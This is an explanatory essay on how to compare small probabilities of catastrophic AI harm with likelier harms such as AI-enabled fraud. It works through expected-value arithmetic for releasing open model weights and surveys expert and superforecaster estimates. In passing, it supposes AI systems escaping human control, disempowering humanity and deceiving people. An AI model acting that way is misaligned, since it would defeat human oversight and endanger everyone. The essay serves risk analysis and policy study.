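# How to weigh small probabilities of catastrophic AI harm against more likely risks

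## The decision and the terms it needs

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are already common. Criminals use AI systems for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make sexual images of people without their consent. Other harms have not happened and may never happen, such as a pandemic engineered with a model's help, or AI systems that escape human control and kill a large part of humanity. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between harms that are already documented and risks that are more uncertain but could be severe. Governments and AI companies cannot work on everything at once, and a precaution against one harm often has drawbacks elsewhere, so they need a way to compare modest, nearly certain harms with vast, improbable ones.

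A company has just trained a large language model and has to decide whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model. The case for publishing is serious. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), an essay by Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company behind the open-weight model Inkling, argues that publication puts AI development in many hands, lets outsiders inspect the developer's choices, and keeps expertise from collecting in a few laboratories. It also concedes that criminals can use public weights as freely as anyone else, and that a release is irreversible. So the company expects some extra fraud and break-ins if it publishes, and it sees a small chance that somebody will use the model to cause a disaster. Withholding the weights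 would mean giving up the benefits of publication.

Companies face this choice. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has long published its models' weights, issued a policy of withholding the weights of its most capable models unless it had documented a sufficient safety margin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The document was gone from DeepSeek's website within a day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网).

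### Probability, severity and catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, measured in deaths, injuries, money or something else. Probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, it can represent an objective chance, one person's degree of belief, or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. An insurer can estimate the probability of a burglary from how often burglaries have happened, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. A figure such as "one in a hundred" for an AI catastrophe is therefore a degree of belief, and its reliability depends on the reasons behind it.

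Tail risk is the improbable, very severe end of the range of possible harms. The word "catastrophe" has no agreed size. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a low threshold for "catastrophic risk", which includes an event that kills or seriously injures 51 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. Other writers reserve the word for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. That is about 16 million times the Californian figure, so a probability of "catastrophe" cannot be interpreted unless its author gives the threshold. An existential catastrophe is more severe still, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

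A capability jump is an advance in AI abilities much larger than the earlier trend predicted for that period. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls such an event a discontinuity and measures it by how many years earlier the progress came than the old trend predicted. An advance that arrives ten years early counts as ten years of progress at once. A company that judged its model safe to publish because earlier models were safe is assuming that no such jump occurred in between.

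### Expected value

The standard way to combine probability with severity is expected value: the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For an act A with possible outcomes o, the formula is

EV(A) = Σ P(o if A) × V(o)

where P(o if A) is the probability of the outcome if someone performs the act, V(o) is the value of the outcome, and Σ means "add up over all the outcomes". The simplest rule of choice is to take the act with the highest total.

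The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the formula with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is a nuisance but keeps the walker dry, so it has a value of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the values are instead 4 for carrying it, 8 for staying dry without it and 2 for getting wet, the walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. The ranking alone is therefore not enough to make the decision. The same is true for AI, where everyone agrees that a catastrophe is worse than a wave of fraud, but the decision depends on how much worse.

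For the company with the new model, suppose that publishing is worth +10 units if no catastrophe follows and −500 if one does, and that withholding is worth 0. The +10 is a net figure, the benefits of publication minus the fraud, cybercrime and other ordinary harm that the company expects. These numbers are inventions to show the method, and nobody has measured the value of publishing a model on such a scale. If p is the probability that publishing leads to a catastrophe, then

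EV(publish) = (1 − p) × 10 + p × (−500) = 10 − 510p

At a one in a hundred probability of catastrophe, the good outcome contributes 9.9 and the catastrophe subtracts 5, so the expected value of publishing is +4.9. At one in a thousand, it is 9.99 − 0.5 = +9.49. Both are higher than the 0 for withholding, so on expected value the company should publish. The two options are equal when 10 − 510p = 0, which gives p = 10/510, or about 1.96%. In general, for a gain G and a loss L, the break-even probability is G/(G + L).

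Ordinary harms also count in this calculation and can change the decision. Suppose the extra fraud turns out 5 units worse than the company expected, so that publication without catastrophe is worth +5 instead of +10. At a one in a hundred probability of catastrophe, the expected value drops from +4.9 to −0.05, and the company should withhold. The probability of catastrophe hasn't changed, but that risk had already removed about half of the original gain, and the additional fraud removes the rest.

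If the catastrophe is fifty times larger, a loss of 25,000 units, and the gain is again +10, the break-even probability falls to 10/25,010, about 0.04% or one in 2,500. Even at a probability of one in a thousand, the expected value of publishing is 9.99 − 25 = −15.01.

| Probability of catastrophe if the company publishes | Expected value, loss of 500 | Expected value, loss of 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
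| One in a hundred | +4.9 | −240.1 |
| One in a thousand | +9.49 | −15.01 |
| Break-even probability | 1.96% | 0.04% |

So two people can agree that the probability is one in a thousand and still disagree about publishing, because one has a catastrophe of 500 units in mind and the other a catastrophe of 25,000. That factor of fifty is small compared with the gap between the Californian threshold and a tenth of humanity. The choice of unit doesn't matter, because multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which option is better. At a given probability, the better option depends on the ratio of the possible gain to the possible loss, which is 1 to 50 for the first person and 1 to 2,500 for the second.

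### The taxi and the operating table

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström argues that releasing GPT-5, which the AI company OpenAI was preparing to do at the time, also means accepting a risk of disaster for a benefit far smaller than the harm the disaster would do. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* similarly imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

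A 1% risk seems outrageous in the taxi, even though the same 1% came out in favour of publishing, because the passenger's possible loss is so much larger than the gain. A passenger with 40 years left to live who takes a 1% chance of losing them gives up 146 days of life in expectation to save five minutes. The break-even probability is about one in four million. Expected value is therefore enough reason to refuse the driver, without any special fear of rare disasters. Anyone who applies this example to AI has to show that the ratio of loss to gain is lopsided there too. Häggström thinks it is, by many orders of magnitude.

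Häggström concedes three differences between the cases. The taxi passenger knows the probability, whereas no reliable estimate exists for the release of a new AI model. The stakes with AI are far greater on both sides, since a model could do much more good than saving five minutes, and eight billion lives are at risk instead of four. And the taxi driver asks the passengers, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked few or none of the people whose lives may be at risk. Häggström holds that all three differences strengthen the duty of restraint. The lack of consent surely does, and the expected-value calculation leaves it out. The other two are less clear. The unknown probability could be below 1% as well as above it. Larger stakes support restraint only if the possible harm grows by a larger factor than the possible benefit, because multiplying both by the same number leaves the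 break-even point unchanged. That is plausible when the harm is the death of everyone, but it needs a separate argument.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers to compare the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will soon do so. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could prevent most of these deaths. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years of life left without superintelligence and 1,400 if it arrives and goes well. Launching it then raises life expectancy as long as the probability that everyone dies is below 97%. This threshold comes from the break-even formula, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. If the gain were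 only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

The startling 97% threshold comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400 years. Bostrom's model also counts only people alive today. In his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to the omission of future generations and to Bostrom's silence about consent. Their dispute is about whether to build superintelligence at all, and a company that withholds one model's weights does not thereby give up a cure for ageing. Still, Bostrom's remark about the baseline applies to the smaller decision. If defenders would have used the open model to find and repair flaws in software, withholding it loses that benefit. If that loss is 3 units, withholding is worth −3 instead of 0, and the break-even probability rises from 1.96% to 13/510, about 2.55%.

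### What the arithmetic leaves open

Given the numbers, the calculation takes one line. Nearly all the disagreement is over what the numbers should be and whether to use this calculation to decide at all.

Some people who have studied the probability of catastrophic AI harm put it at one in a hundred, and others at one in a thousand. They include both AI researchers and superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. That record may be a poor guide to how well they can forecast an unprecedented event. In the worst case, the decision must be made under deep uncertainty, where informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or even list the possible outcomes. An estimate that was sound for last year's models may also be badly wrong after a jump in capabilities.

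Putting the harms on a common scale requires moral judgements, because fraud causes financial loss and distress, a pandemic kills people, and extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. Even with such a scale, it is debatable whether a 1% chance of losing 500 units is exactly as bad as a certain loss of 5. A risk-averse person gives bad outcomes more weight than expected value does. The opposite worry is fanaticism, the view that any tiny chance of a large enough outcome can outweigh a sure, moderate one. Häggström is uneasy about this. He gives serious weight to the calculation that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he declines to call the risk forbidden on that basis alone.

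Regulators and companies also rarely want to repeat the calculation for every model. They may prefer a risk threshold, which limits the probability of a harm of a given size, or a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability that triggers set safety measures. Häggström points out that the risks allowed under such limits can add up across releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% probability of extinction from AI development as a whole. If each developer instead allowed itself 2% for each release, and the risks were independent, humanity's chance of survival would fall below one half after 35 releases.

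Waiting to act makes sense if a warning event is likely, that is, a smaller harm that shows a larger one is possible while there is still time to act. It makes less sense if the first clear sign would be the catastrophe itself. Money and staff used to prevent rare disasters also can't be used against fraud that is happening now, unless the same measure helps against both.

The company with the finished model faces two more unknowns. The first is marginal risk, the risk that publishing adds to what would exist anyway. The p in the company's calculation should cover only this added risk, which may be close to zero if an equally capable model is already public. The second is the value of keeping the choice open. A company that withholds its weights can still publish them next year, when it may know more, but assigning 0 to withholding leaves out the value of that option.

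## Who says one in a hundred and who says one in a thousand

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people forecast uncertain events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts who forecast the course of AI every month. The panel has 339 members from industry, academia and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with catastrophes, and the institute reports the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

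For the main question, forecasters estimated the probability of an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. They did so for two assumed speeds of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. If progress is slow, the median expert answer (the middle one when all are ranked by size) is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

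The same panel gave both one in a hundred and roughly one in a thousand as answers to the same question. Its median estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 is one in 1,250 with slow progress and one in a hundred with rapid progress. In the slow scenario, the median reaches one in a hundred by 2050.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk, because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected a warning event to lead to protective rules before it got that far. The panel also forecast the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause, including war and disease. Under rapid progress, the median forecast was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% under slow progress.

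Neither scenario is an overall forecast, which would also need a probability for each speed of progress. Progress in the rapid scenario is much faster than the panel expected a month earlier. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in about 2050. AGI here meant an affordable system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. But the panel may have underestimated the pace of progress. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before that survey closed, the evaluator METR had measured 3.1 hours for a model from the AI company Anthropic.

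### The smaller disaster that most forecasters expect

Wave 9 respondents also estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance that it happens by 2035. They most often had in mind an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or a cyberattack. California's definition of a "catastrophe" uses almost the same death threshold, so the panel comes close to calling a catastrophe, as that state defines it, more likely than not.

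The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The panel's median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario. Expected cybercrime losses are therefore about 50% higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, while the probability of catastrophe by 2050 is five times as high. Expecting rapid progress is a reason to worry more about both risks, and to give catastrophe more weight relative to cybercrime.

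### Why the Delphi study's figures are so much higher

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran three rounds with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It divided AI risk into 24 kinds. For each kind, experts who knew the area estimated the probability of five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, with the five probabilities adding up to 100%. The experts assumed that governments and companies would take no new precautions.

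For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10%. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, and 21% for people's use of AI in cyberattacks and weapons. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for the joint probability. With a 10% probability for each risk, that calculation would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years.

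These numbers are far above the 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 that Saeri and colleagues quote from forecasting tournaments. To explain the gap, they point to the definition of catastrophe. The Delphi study counted one million deaths as catastrophic, while the tournaments required about 800 million. Death was also just one of ten kinds of harm on the study's scale, so a loss of more than $100 billion, a total surveillance state or a global collapse of democracy counted too. The harm did not have to come from a single event. By the FBI's figures, losses from cyber-enabled crime would total more than $100 billion in five years if they stayed at their 2025 level, although AI causes only part of those losses.

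The LEAP answers partly support this explanation, but the definition cannot account for the whole gap. About a quarter of the 62% probability of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage falls by the end of 2031, which makes roughly 15%. That is in the same range as the Delphi figures, but it covers AI harm of every kind and uses a much lower death threshold, whereas the Delphi experts gave 10% or more to each of 18 separate risks.

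Part of the remaining difference comes from how the answers are averaged. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the tournaments report medians. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The answer format may also matter, since an expert with no opinion who spread the points evenly over the five levels would give the worst level 20%.

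The choice of experts probably also raised the figures. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own area. Saeri and colleagues concede that such people may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

### Experts, superforecasters and safety leaders

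The range of 0.01% to 0.35% matches two medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 forecasters worked in teams on the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the results for AI. Among 30 AI experts, the median probability of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity was 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100. Among 88 superforecasters, the medians were 0.01% and 2.13%, respectively. For extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the median was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

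The 2022 experts thus gave a higher figure for 2100 (12%) than the LEAP experts later gave even for rapid progress (10%). The two groups contain different people, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the tournament's experts on all subjects and 9% of its superforecasters said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about extinction from AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

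In 2026, superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a higher probability than the experts did, so they are not generally less worried about AI. In 2022, the two groups disagreed about how often harm from AI would grow to kill a tenth of humanity or everyone.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree so much. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them read and argue for eight weeks. They forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% over the eight weeks, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so these figures mark two ends of the debate and don't measure what experts or forecasters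 in general believe.

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including major population decline and very low well-being, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. So a sceptic can put the risk at 0.12% by 2100 and still worry seriously about AI in the longer run, and many of the sceptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high.

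People who work on preventing such catastrophes give even higher estimates. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The question did not specify AI as the cause. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, the mean 34% and the lowest answer 5%.

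This sample was selected in several ways. People who think the risk is small seldom make a career of preventing it, the organisers decided whom to invite, and only some attendees let their answers appear. The 25% figure describes what this community believes and shouldn't be presented as the view of AI researchers, whose median in 2023 was 5%. Self-selection can be even stronger in other audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of around 50% before the talks at a public event on the subject at Harvard in 2026.

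Individual researchers' figures are even harder to compare. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend, put the probability that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites this estimate and two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

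The table leaves out these personal estimates and the 2023 survey of researchers, which set no date. Every figure in the table is a median except the Delphi result, which is a mean.

| Who and when | Harm | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of humanity dies | 1% | 5% | 10% |
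| LEAP experts, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | – | 62% | – |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | – | 70% | – |
| Delphi study, 272 experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar | At least 10% for each of 18 risks | – | – |
| Tournament, 30 AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament, 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
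| Tournament, 29 AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Tournament, 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Concerned group, 11 people, 2023 | Extinction or collapse of civilisation | – | – | 20% |
| Sceptics, 11 people, 2023 | Extinction or collapse of civilisation | – | – | 0.12% |
| Safety leaders, 59 people, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | – | – | 25% |

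### Converting one horizon into another

Two estimates with different end dates become comparable as yearly probabilities. Suppose the probability r of a catastrophe is the same every year. The chance of getting through T years without one is then (1 − r) multiplied by itself T times, so the probability p of a catastrophe within T years is

p = 1 − (1 − r)^T

and solving for r gives

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

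For 10% by 2100, T is about 75 years and r = 1 − 0.9^(1/75), or about 0.14% a year, which is one in 700. When p is small, dividing it by the number of years gives almost the same answer (10% / 75 = 0.13%). When p is large, division gives too low a figure. The panel's 62% by 2050 is equivalent to 3.9% a year, but division gives only 2.5%.

The panel gives a 10% chance by 2100 with rapid progress, while Hubinger gives 10% within ten years. Hubinger's figure is about 1.05% a year, more than seven times the panel's yearly rate, and it refers to extinction, which is a narrower harm. Journalists can get the time horizon wrong when they restate a forecast. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's words "within the next decade" and then restates the claim as a 10% chance by 2030, which more than doubles the yearly risk, to about 2.4%.

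The formula also converts a yearly risk into the risk over a longer period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching expert teams at solving laboratory problems in virology. Over 25 years, a yearly risk of 0.3% comes to about 7%, and one of 1.5% to about 31%.

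A forecast with several dates lets us test the assumption that the yearly rate is constant. The assumption fits the panel's smaller disaster well. At 3.9% a year, the probability by the end of 2035 would be 31%. The experts' own answers also give 31%, because they put half of their 62% probability on the disaster happening by 2035. The assumption fits catastrophe less well. If AI progress is rapid, the medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards, so the average of 0.14% understates the risk in the years for which a regulator is now making rules. These yearly rates are approximate, since the median answer for each date may come from a different expert.

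The 2023 sceptics are an extreme case. If their 30% probability over a thousand years were spread at a constant rate, the probability before 2100 would be 2.7%, over twenty times the 0.12% they gave. Their figure for 2100 covered a narrower set of harms, and they expected AI to gain its influence much later.

### How one belief gives different numbers

Changing the definition of catastrophe can move the same people's estimates from about one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The sceptics in the 2023 project put the chance of extinction or the collapse of civilisation by 2100 at 0.12%. Their median was 1% when they were asked whether more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100.

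An assumption about AI progress can change an estimate nearly as much. After the 2022 tournament, 78 of the superforecasters answered a further survey. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%, about one in 450. Hadshar reports that it was 1% when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. Two people who agree about how dangerous AGI would be can therefore give different numbers because one doubts that it will arrive in time.

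The same beliefs can lead a person to say one in a hundred or one in a thousand, depending on the speed of AI progress, the period and the outcome in question. For example, someone might put the yearly probability of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity at 0.2% with rapid progress and 0.02% with slow progress, which is close to what the LEAP medians imply for the years to 2030. Over five years, that is 1% with rapid progress and 0.1% with slow progress. Over fifty years of slow progress, it is 1% again. If this person also thinks that one such catastrophe in four ends in extinction, which is the ratio between the tournament experts' two figures for 2100, then the probability of extinction with rapid progress is about 0.1% over two years and 1% over twenty.

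A careless choice among such figures can reverse a decision. In the example with a loss of 500 units, the company with the new model had a break-even probability of 1.96%. If it took p from the panel's rapid scenario, it would publish using the 1% figure for 2030 but withhold using the 5% figure for 2050. Neither figure is the p it needs, because the panel forecast the effects of all AI worldwide, not the marginal risk of one release.

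## How far to trust a small probability

All of these figures could be worthless. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They say that a government owes people a reason when it restricts what they may do, and that a number its author can't explain is not a reason. Their example is limits on open models, which would require the people and companies who benefit from those models to make a sacrifice because of a speculative risk. They don't object to forecasts as research, or to companies using them, so their argument applies directly to a regulator but only indirectly to the company with the new model.

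One way to justify a probability to a sceptic is to count how often the outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. For car accidents, the choice of class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

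Researchers can also deduce a probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research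 Institute, says in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' median was then still about eight times as high.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They find the reasons the estimates might be too low less persuasive, and leave them out because they think those who want to restrict freedom should bear the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a debate, but it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

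### Can a track record expose an exaggerated risk?

A forecaster who can't explain a number might still point to a good record. Two common ways to score a record are the logarithmic score and the Brier score. The logarithmic score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse ones score further below it. The Brier score, in the notation of *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025), is

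B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Here a lower score is better.

| Forecast | Logarithmic score if nothing happens | Logarithmic score if the event happens | Brier score if nothing happens | Brier score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | −4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| One in a million | −0.000001 | −13.8 | 0.000000000001 | 1.00 |

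A forecaster who gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event almost always loses a hundredth of a point or less, but one who gives zero to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this difference pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. They add in a footnote that, more exactly, the best number to report is the mean of the range. But the mean is also the right number for an expected-value calculation. A person who gives equal weight to one in a hundred and one in a million should use about one in two hundred.

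Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, to show how little we can learn from a forecaster's record. Both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that it never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor find that F would need about a hundred million (10⁸) forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better score than G under the logarithmic score, and a trillion (10¹²) under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a systematic overestimate of tail risks.

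Call G's floor ε, here 0.01. On an event with a true probability p below ε, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which F and G agree, this comes to about ε²/4, or 0.000025 points per event. Under the Brier score the advantage is ε³/3, or 0.00000033. Narayanan and Kapoor take the variance of a single event's score (how widely it scatters) to be about 0.1, and the effect of chance on an average over N events shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. For advantages this small to stand out from chance, N has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives their two figures.

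Those figures depend on an odd feature of the set-up: F and G forecast different events. F may simply get a harder batch, and nearly all of the luck comes from ordinary events on which the two would have given the same answer. In a tournament, everyone forecasts the same events. F and G then score exactly the same on 99% of them, and only the rest can separate the two. The difference between their logarithmic scores has a mean of ε²/4 per event and a variance of about ε²/4 as well. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the average difference has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so

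N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 11/ε² ≈ 110,000

For the Brier score, the variance is about ε⁴/3, and

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8/ε² ≈ 80,000

This approximation is rough because the result depends on a handful of rare events, but the order of magnitude is right. With shared events, either score requires about 10⁵ forecasts.

Of those forecasts, only the 1,000 or so about events with a true probability below 1% help to tell F from G. G expects roughly ten of these events to happen, and about five do. A tournament that asked only about rare events could therefore tell the two forecasters apart with about 1,000 questions. G overestimates the number of rare events only by a factor of two, and a forecaster who says 1% about one-in-a-million events is much easier to detect. If none of 300 independent events of this kind happens, the forecaster's estimates gave that outcome only a 5% chance.

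A forecaster's record can therefore sometimes expose an exaggerated tail risk, but this is hard. The 2022 tournament had only 172 questions, and an organiser can't know beforehand which events have a true probability below 1%. The bigger obstacle is that skill may not carry over from one subject to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with a superb record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the prediction. The same doubt applies equally to AI forecasts of one in a million and of 10%, and testing forecasters on more questions about ordinary rare events would not remove it.

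### The first 38 outcomes

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster couldn't beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend.

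Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who insists on using the extinction estimates to prefer the superforecasters' figures, because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than subject experts. The results on the 38 questions don't support that preference. The experts did better on AI, although both groups underestimated progress. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved, and experts had given 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

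Four tests are a small sample, and surprises on them tend to occur together. Still, anyone whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress, as the superforecasters' partly did, now has a reason to raise it. A forecaster who expected capable AI but thought it would be harmless has learned much less from the Olympiad. The institute found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about long-run risk, so the record doesn't yet favour either 3% or 0.38%. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030.

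### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

The wording of a question can affect the answer more than anything the respondent knows about AI. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, as Karger describes in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris. When people answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. The institute then gave the same people a list of eight or ten events of known probability, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median for all causes fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and the median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

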